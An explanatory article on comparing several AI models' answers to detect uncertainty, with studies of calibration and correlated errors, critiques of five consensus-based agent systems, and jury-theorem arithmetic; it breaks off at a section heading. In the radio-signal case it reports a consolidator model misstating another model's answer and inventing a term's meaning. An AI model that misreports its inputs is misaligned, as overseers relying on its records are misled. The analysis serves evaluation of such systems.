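# Comparing the answers of several AI models to expose uncertainty and explain agent decisions

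## Asking several AI models the same question

A language model is a computer system that has learned from large amounts of text how to answer written prompts. A vision-language model also accepts images. Developers build these models into agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in steps, often using tools such as a search engine or a database. Many agents rely on a single model at each step, but an agent can instead send the same prompt to several models, keep every answer, and check where they agree and differ before it acts. Researchers call the set of models a consortium, a council, an ensemble or a panel. A panel is heterogeneous when its models come from different developers or model families. Such models are trained separately, though often on overlapping data.

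Suppose a letting agency uses an agent to answer letters from tenants. A tenant asks how much notice she must give before moving out. The agent puts her question, her tenancy agreement and a later amendment into one prompt and sends it unchanged to three models, none of which sees the others' answers. Two models answer 30 days and cite the agreement. The third answers 60 days and cites the amendment. The agent stores all three answers word for word and compares them. It could send the majority answer, or pass all three to a further model, the consolidator, which writes the final reply. It could also refer the matter to a member of staff. If the staff member finds that the amendment is in force, the majority was wrong and the referral has saved the tenant from giving too little notice. But all three models might have overlooked the amendment and answered 30 days. The agent would then have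 seen full agreement despite a shared error, which is the same wrong answer from two or more models.

### Why people look beyond one model

Asking three models costs more than asking one, and there are cheaper ways to look for doubt. The simplest is to ask the model how sure it is, which works well for some models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with the study's one human volunteer. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and honestly stating 25% each time.

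Results on longer work are less encouraging. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six flagship models 41 questions about an invented folder of finance and insurance documents and ran each question three times. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or above out of 100. Its confidence averaged 98.5, but it was right 83% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. When it stated a confidence of 90 or above, both its average confidence and its accuracy were about 95%. Sánchez then added irrelevant documents, and 120 of the 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence (72%) were at 80 or above. A revised scoring lowers that share to about half, and the exact figure means little with only 41 questions, but confident wrong answers were common under every scoring Sánchez tried.

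Confidence can also differ more between models than between a model's right and wrong answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) studied how models judge an author's age. For five of six frontier models, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so stated confidence depended mainly on which model gave the answer.

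The other check that takes little compute is to ask the same model again. Models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce several answers, and self-consistency is the degree to which those answers match. When a model is guessing, its answers should vary, and they often do. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a model repeats the same wrong answer. They drew 15 extra samples for each question and labelled an error self-consistent when every sample had the same wrong meaning as the model's main answer. Across nine model sizes, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly.

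Reasoning, the mode in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, may add to the problem. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same two Qwen3 models, so that differences in training could not explain the results. He measured how often two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same problem match. The rate rose with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, including from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so the accuracy of a vote among samples changed little. But a unanimous vote means less on the problems that the model still gets wrong. In an exploratory check in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had an average self-consistency of 0.94 on 48 hard science questions, yet its most common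 answer was right on only 58% of them.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, distinguish between a model that lacks the answer and shows uncertainty, and one that is wrong but confident, so that nothing in its own output reveals the mistake. For example, when asked when the United States entered the Second World War, Llama-3-8B confidently gives 1942, while Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another family, assigns that answer a low probability (the correct year is 1941). A second model can help because it may make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues offer some early support for this. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This result covers one pair of models, and the other 90.4% includes questions on which Llama was wrong in some other way.

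### Two kinds of uncertainty and a way to score them

A confident error is a wrong answer that a model gives repeatedly or with high probability. Much of the research on panels describes such errors with two terms from statistics, used in a slightly unusual way. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the spread among repeated answers from one model. It defines epistemic uncertainty as doubt about whether that model is the right one to trust, and estimates it from how far the model's answers differ from those of other models. A confident error has low aleatoric uncertainty, but its epistemic uncertainty is high if the other models answer differently.

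The usual definitions concern the question as well as the model. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, start from the true distribution of correct answers, p*, and the model's own distribution, p. Total uncertainty is their cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The first part, the entropy H(p*), is aleatoric, so more training cannot remove it. It is zero when a question has one right answer, such as the English county where Judi Dench was born. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" it is 0.63, based on an estimated true distribution of 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. The second part, which is epistemic, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. By the measure of Hamidieh and colleagues, a model that always answers "Elsa" has no aleatoric uncertainty, even though the question has 0.63 under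 the definition used here. Both usages are valid, but a reader comparing papers has to check which one each paper uses.

Researchers usually judge an uncertainty score by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. Suppose two wrong answers have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three right answers have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong answer has the higher score in all but one (0.4 and 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every wrong answer above every right one give 1. For one Llama model on science questions, Tan and colleagues found that a standard consistency check reached 0.88 on scattered errors but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on self-consistent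 ones.

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks answers, and a score can rank them well yet improve few decisions. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting a single model's votes by confidence, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after statistical correction.

### Where disagreement comes from

Researchers were comparing models long before language models existed. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, combined similar neural networks to reduce classification errors. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, used disagreement between models to choose which examples to label. They trained a committee of learners on the same examples, looked for an input on which the committee split in half, asked a teacher for the correct label, and trained again. In their simplest case, the learner must locate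 a hidden number between 0 and 1 by guessing and being told whether each guess is too high or too low. Random guesses soon provide little information, because most fall outside the range still in doubt. A guess that splits the committee always falls inside that range, and the error then shrinks exponentially with the number of guesses. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, measured an ensemble's disagreement on unlabelled data and used it to help estimate the ensemble's error.

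Every member of the committee in Seung and colleagues' work fitted all the examples so far, and an exact rule existed that the members could learn, so they could disagree only where the examples had not yet settled the answer. Language models also disagree because one of them lacks a fact, but there are at least five other causes, several of which have nothing to do with error.

Models may disagree because the prompt is ambiguous. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), nine models scored political actors on their stance towards "the regime". For one actor, five models gave −9 or −10 and four gave scores between +7 and +8. The models largely agreed on the facts but differed over which constitutional order "regime" referred to. Three language models coded the 22 widest disagreements on this scale and attributed 64% of them to this kind of difference in interpretation, though the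 coders matched on only 76% of pairwise judgments. A more careful prompt would presumably have removed much of the gap.

Ambiguity and missing knowledge can be hard to tell apart. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) treats ambiguity as dependent on the model. For example, if a question could refer to more than one film and a model has learned only about the 2016 one, it answers "Scarlett Johansson" and has no indication that another reading exists. Larger models tend to find more of the possible readings, so models of unequal ability may disagree on a question even when the weakest finds only one reading.

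Some questions have several valid answers. Tomov and colleagues contrast two questions about diabetes. The first asks which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, and the only correct answer is insulin. The second asks which medication someone with type 2 diabetes should take, and metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible answers. Three models could each name a different drug with full confidence, so they would disagree completely even though none of them was wrong.

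Models also differ in the values their developers train into them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values and sent them to twelve models. One request asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs, so the model must choose between following the instruction and being honest with the board. The twelve models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Most of these have no single correct answer, and a majority vote among models would only show which priorities are common among developers.

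Differences in wording matter least, as long as the comparison recognises when two answers mean the same thing. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer, but a program that compares text letter by letter would count them as two.

Malfunction explains more disagreements between models than one might expect. In *Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse* (2025), two models classified sentences from campaign groups and disagreed 21,310 times. In 5,660 of those cases (26.6%), the Llama model had failed to answer in the required format, often because the input was something like "Sure." and contained nothing to classify. Faulty reference answers can also make models appear to differ in quality. *Doc2CI* (2026), a study of models that write configuration files for software testing, examined 86 of the largest gaps between models and attributed 68 of them to incomplete outputs,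 faulty reference files or equally valid alternatives. Only the remaining 18 could count as evidence that one model was better than another.

These causes call for different responses. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a system should look up the answer or decline to give one when knowledge is missing, and ask the user to clarify when the prompt is ambiguous. When several answers are valid, any of them will do. An agent can't choose the right response from a single uncertainty score, because the score doesn't identify the cause. The researchers wrote 539 questions in three versions, one for each cause, and tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models. Every method ranked answers less well when the questions went beyond missing knowledge. The ranking score for stated confidence fell furthest when several answers were valid, from 0.61 to 0.26, where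 0 is random and 1 is perfect. These methods each used a single model, but reducing a panel's answers to one number also hides the cause of the uncertainty.

### Three claims to test separately

Supporters of panels make different claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The most modest claim is that answers are wrong more often when the models disagree than when they agree. A stronger claim is that agreement indicates truth, so an agent can act on a unanimous answer without further checks.

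Disagreement between models can be a good warning of error and still miss many errors. Suppose a panel of models answers 1,000 questions. The models disagree on 200, and the panel's final answer is wrong on 100 of those. They agree on the other 800 and are wrong on 80. The error rate is 50% when they disagree, compared with 10% when they agree. But 80 of the 180 errors (44%) occur when all the models agree, and someone who reviews only the disagreements would miss them. A 10% error rate might be acceptable for a letting agency but not for a hospital pharmacy.

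The last claim is that comparing the answers explains the decision. *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Bandara, Hewa and colleagues, 2025) makes this claim directly, and treats the stored answers and the visible differences between them as the explanation. Accuracy figures cannot test this, because a correct decision can come with an unfaithful explanation, meaning one that does not match what produced the output. In the letting agency example, the stored answers would usefully show the staff member that one model relied on the amendment. They would not show why the other two did not, or whether a consolidator that replied "30 days" had counted the answers or read the agreement.

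The stored answers show predictive multiplicity, where several comparably accurate models give different answers on the same case. A tenant might reasonably want to know that her notice period depended on which model the agency had bought. To find out whether the comparison also explains the final reply, a researcher would have to change or remove one stored answer, rerun the consolidator and see whether the reply changes.

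## Case reports: five agent systems built on model comparison

Bandara and colleagues treat the stored answers as the explanation of an agent's decision, and they support this view with five agent systems of their own. The systems, which share one design, write podcast scripts, interpret muscle reflexes, grade gum disease, suggest psychiatric diagnoses and classify radio signals. The paper includes the prompts and a worked example for each, so readers can check much of what happened between the models' answers and the final decision.

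### From one prompt to one decision

The design begins like the letting agency example. An orchestration program sends one prompt, with any photograph or transcript, to three models and stores their answers. Each model works in isolation, because a model that read an earlier answer might follow it. The program then combines the original task and the three answers into one text and sends it to the consolidator.

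The consolidator alone decides the result. It compares the answers, looks for conflicts, removes repetition and unsupported claims, and writes the final version. Where the models disagree, it can settle the point, lower its stated confidence or mark the point as uncertain. It is not supposed to add findings of its own. It can choose a well-argued minority answer, which a vote could not, but all five prompts tell it to prefer whatever several models support. The four prompts for diagnosis and classification also tell it to treat a finding from a single model with caution. The consolidator can therefore choose a mistake shared by two models over a correct answer from one.

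Bandara and colleagues intend the consolidator to make the system responsible, by enforcing rules before the agent acts, and the panel to make it explainable. They write that explainability "emerges naturally from observable differences between models", so nobody has to write an explanation afterwards. But each model answers only once per case, so the design can't show whether a disagreement comes from random variation within a model or a lasting difference between two models.

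Another limit is the consolidator, which in four of the five cases is gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both versions as text-only. Yet the consolidator prompts for the reflex, dental and radio systems list the image among the inputs, and the dental prompt requires the model to stay grounded in "image evidence". A text-only model can compare three descriptions of a photograph, but it can't check them against the photograph. A consolidator that accepts images would remove this problem without any other change to the design.

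### How the researchers evaluated the systems

Bandara and colleagues report that the design improved robustness, transparency and trust in all five applications compared with single-model systems. For the podcast agent, they also report substantially fewer invented statements. The paper supports these claims with individual examples and contains no aggregate accuracy figures, calibration results or user study. The researchers say they looked beyond accuracy to properties such as how visible disagreement is and how the system handles unsupported claims, but these can be measured too. A researcher could count the unsupported claims before and after consolidation, check whether findings marked "high confidence" are right more often than the rest, or ask clinicians to look for errors with and without the stored answers.

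At least two of the cases had enough data for a larger test, and the group had already described them in separate papers. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2025), in *Standardization of Neuromuscular Reflex Analysis*, had about 1,200 annotated records and set aside a sixth of them, about 200, for testing. *Standardization of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2025) divided about 2,000 records in the same way, which leaves roughly 330 for testing. Neither paper gives the share of test records that the panel or the consolidator got right. Both show training curves for one model, followed by selected examples. They also give the same training time (1,627 seconds) and peak memory use (14.605 GB), although one dataset consists of images and the other of transcripts. At least one set of figures probably belongs to a different training run.

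*Proof-of-TBI* (2025), which describes an earlier system of the same design for mild traumatic brain injury, comes closer to reporting an aggregate result. It includes a confusion matrix, a table of how often a model mistakes one category for another. But the matrix covers only one member of the panel, and its categories are four types of MRI scan, so it measures recognition of the scan type, not injury detection. The paper illustrates the consolidator's work with a single scan.

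The next table compares the five systems and shows how much doubt each prompt lets a panel model express. Bandara and colleagues do not score their examples against the reference answers. The scores and discrepancies below come from a separate comparison of the published prompts, outputs and reference answers. Because each application has only one example, this comparison can show how an error arises but not how often.

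| Application | Input | Panel | Room for doubt in a panel model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast scripts | News articles | Llama-4, GPT-5, Gemini 3 | Hosts mention gaps and conflicts in the sources |
| H-reflex analysis | Image of a waveform, with notes | Llama-Vision, Pixtral, Qwen2 | A section on confidence and limitations |
| Gingivitis grading | Photograph of the mouth | Llama-Vision, Pixtral, Qwen2 | Notes on uncertainty and poor visibility |
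| Psychiatric diagnosis | Transcript of a conversation | Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen2 | None, unless no diagnosis applies |
| Radio signals | Image of a signal | Llama-Vision, Pixtral, Qwen2 | Only the label "Unknown" |

### Podcast scripts

The podcast agent collects news articles from the web, and each of the three models turns them into a script for two hosts. The shared prompt allows only facts from the articles. In the published example, the articles are about a federal immigration operation in Charlotte, North Carolina.

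The drafts agree on the main points, including the operation's name, the possible use of armoured vehicles and a planned move to New Orleans. But Gemini and GPT-5 write that "scores" of agents are involved, while Llama writes that hundreds could be sent. Only Llama mentions immigration advocates who fear racial profiling, and only GPT-5 mentions social media videos of the arrests and a start on Saturday.

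The final script uses "scores", which two drafts support. It leaves out the advocates but keeps the videos and, with some hedging, the Saturday start, though each of these also came from a single draft. Bandara and colleagues write that the consolidator retains only information with consistent support across the drafts, but their example doesn't match that description. The prompt is more permissive and allows a fact from one draft if it fits the topic and conflicts with nothing in the others. The advocates' criticism appears to meet that test, and the final script doesn't show why the consolidator dropped it.

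Only the articles could show whether Llama invented the criticism or the other two models left it out, and the consolidator may not have had them. Its prompt lists a topic and three drafts as the inputs, and instructs it to rely only on the drafts. But the system in use may differ from the printed prompt. The general design would pass the articles along as part of the task, and the prompt describes the drafts as coming from OpenAI, Gemini and Anthropic, whereas the published drafts come from OpenAI, Gemini and Llama.

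The missing articles matter because Bandara and colleagues say this step restricts the script to verifiable source material. With only the drafts, a consolidator can remove a claim that one model made up, but it can't detect an invention that appears in all three drafts or confirm a true detail that two models left out.

### Reflex waveforms

The H-reflex is a muscle's response to an electrical pulse applied to a nerve. The signal travels to the spinal cord and back, and electrodes on the muscle record a wave. The height and delay of the wave indicate how well this pathway is working, so sports scientists use the reflex to track fatigue and recovery from injury. Experts can interpret the same recording differently, and the system is meant to reduce this disagreement.

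All three panel models had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of a particular task. Their prompt is the most careful of the five. The models must describe the visible features of the wave, give an interpretation and any alternatives, and state the main uncertainties. They must not invent measurements.

Fine-tuning may work against those instructions. The earlier reflex paper by Bandara and colleagues compares Llama-Vision's answers before and after fine-tuning. The first answer was long and loosely organised, but it included doubt about the recovery time because the model had no information about the athlete or the test conditions. The second was short, named a recent hamstring injury and described the recovery. The researchers count this as a clear improvement, and the new answer is easier to use. But if training removes the doubt from each model's answer, readers can learn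 about uncertainty only when the models disagree. All three models also learned from the same records, so a mistake in the labels could affect all of them.

In the consolidated example, the panel models report a smaller and later wave than normal. The final assessment includes these findings and also lists reduced excitability of the motor neurons, less sensitive muscle spindles (the sensors that detect stretch) and recommendations for recovery. If the panel had not already raised these additional points, they came from the consolidator, which did not receive the waveform image. Its prompt in the earlier paper has spaces only for the three written answers.

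### Gingivitis, tooth by tooth

Readers can check the dental example more closely because the paper prints the reference grades next to the models' answers. The system grades gingivitis (gum inflammation) at each tooth from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) and identifies teeth by a standard two-digit code. The first digit is 1 or 2 for the upper jaw and 3 or 4 for the lower. The second digit gives the tooth's position, counting outwards from the middle of the mouth. For example, tooth 13 is the upper right canine.

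A dash in the table means that the answer does not list the tooth.

| Tooth | Reference grade | Pixtral | Qwen2 | Llama-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Upper jaw** | | | | |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 14 | – | – | – | 3 |
| 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 23 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Lower jaw** | | | | |
| 31 | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| 32 | 3 | – | – | 3 |
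| 33 | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| 41 | 3 | – | – | 2 |
| 42 | 3 | – | – | 2 |
| 43 | 3 | – | – | 3 |

In the upper jaw, all three models give the correct grade for teeth 11, 12, 21 and 23. Llama-Vision overgrades tooth 22 and reports severe inflammation at tooth 14, which the reference does not list. The other two models are right about both teeth, so a majority vote would correct both errors. The majority is wrong about tooth 13, where Qwen2 and Llama-Vision give grade 2 and Pixtral gives the correct grade 1. A majority vote would therefore get five of the six inflamed upper teeth right, one fewer than Pixtral alone.

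The upper-jaw results give some support to the modest claim that disagreement is a sign of error. The models disagree on teeth 13, 14 and 22, and these are the only upper teeth where any model is wrong, so a dentist who rechecked only those three would have found every mistake.

The consolidator handles this part of the comparison fairly well. It notes that the grades for some teeth vary between 1 and 2, and it describes the finding at tooth 14 as a possible overestimate. It then reports "mild-to-moderate gingivitis" with high confidence across the six inflamed teeth. This range covers both grades proposed for tooth 13, so the consolidator does not commit to the majority's mistake. It also suggests that the grades may differ because early inflammation falls on the border between two grades. They could equally differ because one model is less accurate than another, and the consolidator has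 no image to check.

The results for the lower jaw are more troubling. Only Llama-Vision reports any findings there. It identifies all six inflamed teeth, grades four correctly, and grades the other two (41 and 42) one grade too low. It also lists tooth 13 under the lower jaw, although 13 is an upper tooth. The consolidator repeats this entry without flagging it, even though the tooth code alone shows the error.

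The consolidator then treats Llama-Vision as less reliable because Pixtral and Qwen2 reported no lower-jaw findings, and it attributes the low reliability to "model disagreement". But those two models' answers do not mention the lower jaw, so neither had said that the lower gums were healthy. The panel prompt asks for an entry for each visible tooth and a note on anything that limits visibility. An answer in that format would have shown whether a model had found no inflammation or had not examined the area, but none of the three printed answers follows it.

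Depending on how the system treats such gaps, the same answers can make the panel score higher than every member or only as high as the weakest. If the system takes a majority vote and counts a missing entry as "no inflammation", it rejects every finding in the lower jaw and gets 5 of the 12 inflamed teeth right. If it instead treats a model that omits a whole jaw as not having voted on that jaw, it accepts Llama-Vision's grades there and gets 9 right. Llama-Vision alone gets 8, Pixtral 6 and Qwen2 5.

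The consolidator still lists the lower-jaw findings, marked as less reliable, and recommends that a clinician review them or take further images before confirming a diagnosis. Bandara and colleagues regard this as responsible handling of uncertainty. That is true when a clinician reads the whole assessment, because they would look at the lower jaw again and probably find the inflammation. But any later step that uses only the high-confidence findings would miss all four teeth with severe gingivitis, since they are all in the lower jaw.

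The consolidator prompts for the dental and reflex systems allow an expert's observation as an optional input. If an evaluation included that observation, the consolidator would have the answer in advance. Nothing in the dental assessment suggests that this happened, but a future test would need to rule it out.

### A psychiatric diagnosis

In the psychiatric system, three fine-tuned language models read a conversation between a patient and a psychiatrist and choose a diagnosis from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. In the very short example, the patient reports flashbacks from an accident and, when asked, says they avoid driving and loud noises. Llama-3 and Mistral answer post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and Qwen2 answers "Unknown". The consolidator chooses PTSD, which matches the reference diagnosis.

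The panel prompt limits what this comparison can reveal because it instructs each model to reply with only the name and code of a disorder, and not to express uncertainty unless no DSM-5 diagnosis applies. A model that rates PTSD as almost certain must give the same answer as one that rates it only slightly more likely than another disorder. The consolidator's prompt then requires a confidence rating of high, moderate or low, which the consolidator has to infer from labels that show no uncertainty apart from any "Unknown".

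The consolidator's reasoning shows why those doubts could matter. Its output notes that acute stress disorder has similar symptoms but occurs within a month of the trauma, and that the conversation does not include the date of the accident. It still chooses PTSD, partly because PTSD "typically lasts longer", but the disorder's typical duration does not show how long this patient has had symptoms. The output also notes that the patient mentions no sleep problems or heightened alertness, and suggests that Qwen2 may have needed more evidence. This is a guess, since Qwen2 gave no reason. Asking for more information would be sensible given this transcript, though, and the consolidator mentions that possibility before choosing the majority's diagnosis.

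Fine-tuning made the model express less uncertainty here as well. *Standardization of Psychiatric Diagnoses* includes Mistral's reply to the same conversation before fine-tuning. The model suggested PTSD but added that a definitive diagnosis requires a full evaluation by a professional. After fine-tuning, it returned only the diagnosis and an incomplete code (309.8 instead of 309.81). The paper presents this change as a gain in precision.

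The paper also prints this conversation, with its correct diagnosis, as its sample of the fine-tuning data. It may have been chosen only to illustrate the format. But if the conversation was in the training set, Llama-3 and Mistral could have memorized the diagnosis, and Qwen2 failed on a case it had already seen. Either way, the example is weak evidence of how the panel would perform on a new patient.

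The record also leaves some doubt about which model made the decision, because the figure attributes the reasoning to OpenAI's o3 in one place and to gpt-oss in another. This is a serious gap in a design that relies on its records for accountability. If gpt-oss made the decision, it is also relevant that OpenAI says the model is not intended for diagnosing or treating disease, despite reporting strong results for it on health questions.

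### A radio signal

The last system is meant to help protect 5G networks by recognising unusual radio signals. A program turns each signal into a spectrogram, an image of the signal's strength across time and frequency. The three vision-language models then label the image. Their prompt gives "Cellular", "WiFi", "Bluetooth" and "Unknown" (matching no known class) as example labels. This example has no reference answer, so a reader can't tell whether the final classification was correct, but can still check whether the consolidator represented its inputs accurately.

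Pixtral and Qwen2 both answered "SSVT unknow", and Llama-Vision answered "unknown". The answers also contain leftover text, including end-of-message markers and the name of a web-page icon. The consolidator reads Pixtral's answer correctly and treats "unknow" as a sign of doubt. But it then reports that Qwen2 "just says" SSVT and concludes that Qwen2 is confident, even though Qwen2 gave the same answer as Pixtral, apart from the leftover text.

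The consolidator also expands SSVT as "Sudden Signal Variation Transient", a type of radio anomaly. None of the displayed answers contains this phrase, and the consolidator's prompt forbids outside knowledge. Its output later suggests checking whether SSVT is a standard term. SSVT may be a misspelling of SSTV, or slow-scan television, which radio amateurs use to send still pictures, though the published example does not settle this. If so, the consolidator described an ordinary type of transmission as an anomaly.

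Invented facts of this sort are a known weakness of gpt-oss. In OpenAI's tests on about 4,000 short factual questions, without web access, the larger version answered 78% incorrectly and 17% correctly, so it declined to answer only about 5%. The smaller version answered 91% incorrectly. A consolidator works mainly from text it is given, which is easier than recalling facts. But an unfamiliar abbreviation can lead it to rely on recall, and these results suggest that it will then usually give an answer even when it lacks the relevant information.

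The two errors affect the conclusion. All three answers include some form of "unknown", which could reasonably mean the panel agreed that the signal matched no known class. Bandara and colleagues write that a signal receives a high-confidence anomaly label when several models label it "Unknown". Here, the consolidator instead finds a majority for SSVT and treats the unknowns as hesitation. Another reading is that "SSVT unknow" was a single label from the training data. A person who knew the labels could tell in seconds which reading was right, but the consolidator had only the text.

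As in the dental case, the final text ends cautiously, calling the SSVT classification tentative and recommending further analysis, which suits such unclear answers. The stored record is useful here too, because anyone can compare Qwen2's exact answer with the consolidator's account and find the mistake. A reader with only the final text would have no reason to doubt that Qwen2 was confident. This does not establish whether the record also explains the decision.

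The published reasoning needs this kind of check. In both the radio and psychiatric examples, it reads like a model's working notes and does not follow the report format the prompt requires. OpenAI warns that such notes can contain hallucinations and advises developers not to show them to users without filtering or summarising them.

### Adding human approval

The dental and radio examples both end with a request for a further check, but the general design does not require anyone to carry it out. The program returns the consolidator's text as the final output. *Flowr* (2026), a later framework for supermarket supply chains, combines a panel with required human approval. Six agents forecast demand, monitor stock, prepare orders, deal with suppliers, plan deliveries and report problems. A supply chain manager must approve each order before the system confirms it with a supplier, and each delivery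 plan before goods leave the distribution centre.

Each alert in *Flowr* also gives the manager the threshold or condition that triggered it. This is easier to verify than a summary of several models' opinions, because the manager can compare a stock warning with the actual stock level. Purchase orders come with a justification for the choice of supplier, which is harder to check because a model writes it. If that model misreported one of the panel's answers, as the consolidator did with Qwen2's, the manager would need the original answers to notice.

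## Theory: what agreement proves when models share errors

In the dental example, two of the three models gave tooth 13 the same wrong grade. One case can't show how much an agent should trust agreement in general, but probability theory shows what that depends on. The oldest relevant result is a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

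*Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) states the theorem for a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half. It also assumes that voters are right or wrong independently, so learning that one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, adding voters (while keeping the number odd) never makes the majority less likely to be right, and the probability that it is right approaches 1 as the group grows. This follows from the law of large numbers. If each voter is right 60% of the time, about 60% of the votes in a very large group will be correct, which is a majority.

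Bandara and colleagues keep their panel models apart so that none can follow another, but this does not make the models independent in Condorcet's sense. Votes that don't influence each other can still have a common cause, such as the same witness, the same textbook or the same noisy room. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's assumption fails for this reason in courtrooms and many expert panels. A panel of models that all receive one prompt is in a similar position. If the letting agency's agent leaves the amendment out of the prompt, thirty models will probably answer "30 days", just as three would.

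### Three models and two options

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right on 80% of them. If their errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

- All three are right: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512
- All three are wrong: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008
- The panel is unanimous: 0.512 + 0.008 = 0.520
- A unanimous answer is right: 0.512 / 0.520 = 0.985, or 98.5%

Each model is wrong on 20% of the questions, and all three are wrong on 0.8%. The three models therefore agree on 0.008 / 0.2 = 4% of any one model's errors and disagree on the other 96%.

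Now suppose the models are independent on only half the questions. On the other half they act as one model, so they all give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. Each figure is now the average of the two halves:

- All three are right: 0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.656
- All three are wrong: 0.5 × 0.008 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.104
- The panel is unanimous: 0.656 + 0.104 = 0.760
- A unanimous answer is right: 0.656 / 0.760 = 0.863, or 86.3%
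- Unanimity hides 0.104 / 0.2 = 52% of any one model's errors

Every model is still right 80% of the time, but the panel is now unanimous on 76% of the questions instead of 52%. About 1 in 7 of its unanimous answers is wrong, compared with 1 in 65 before. Someone who saw only the answers would notice more agreement and might well take it as a good sign.

### The effective number of models

The correlation between two models' errors, r, measures how much the errors overlap. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the models are always wrong on the same questions. In the second example, any two models are both wrong on 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 12% of the questions. That figure would be 4% if their errors were independent and 20% if their errors overlapped completely. Since 12% is halfway between the two, r = 0.5.

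A formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into an effective number of models. Consider the share of the panel that is wrong on a question. If each model's error has variance v, the variance of that share is v/n for n independent models. When every pair has correlation r, it rises to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent models that would give the same variance:

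effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For three models with r = 0.5, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5. Ten models with the same correlation count as about 1.8, and no panel can exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

Researchers have applied the formula to language models that act as judges, for example by choosing the better of two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.56 for three leading models from different companies, which gives an effective number of 1.41, close to the example above. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, their answer matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. If the models had been independent, the expected figure would have been more than 99.9%.

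The effective number measures lost information, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. r describes pairs of models, while a vote depends on how errors fall across the whole panel. Suppose all three models are right on 72% of the questions and all three are wrong on 4%. On the other 24%, two are wrong and one is right, and each model is the correct one equally often. Each model is still right 80% of the time, and each pair is still wrong together on 12% of the questions.

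| How the errors fall | r | Effective number | Unanimous answer right | One model's errors hidden by unanimity | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 3 | 98.5% | 4% | 89.6% |
| As one model on half the questions | 0.5 | 1.5 | 86.3% | 52% | 84.8% |
| Mostly in pairs | 0.5 | 1.5 | 94.7% | 20% | 72.0% |

The last two panels have the same effective number but suit different uses. In the panel whose errors fall in pairs, the majority answer is less accurate than a single model's, but a unanimous answer is fairly reliable. An agency that refers every disagreement to staff would prefer that panel. An agency that always sends the majority answer would do better with the other one.

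### When there are more than two options

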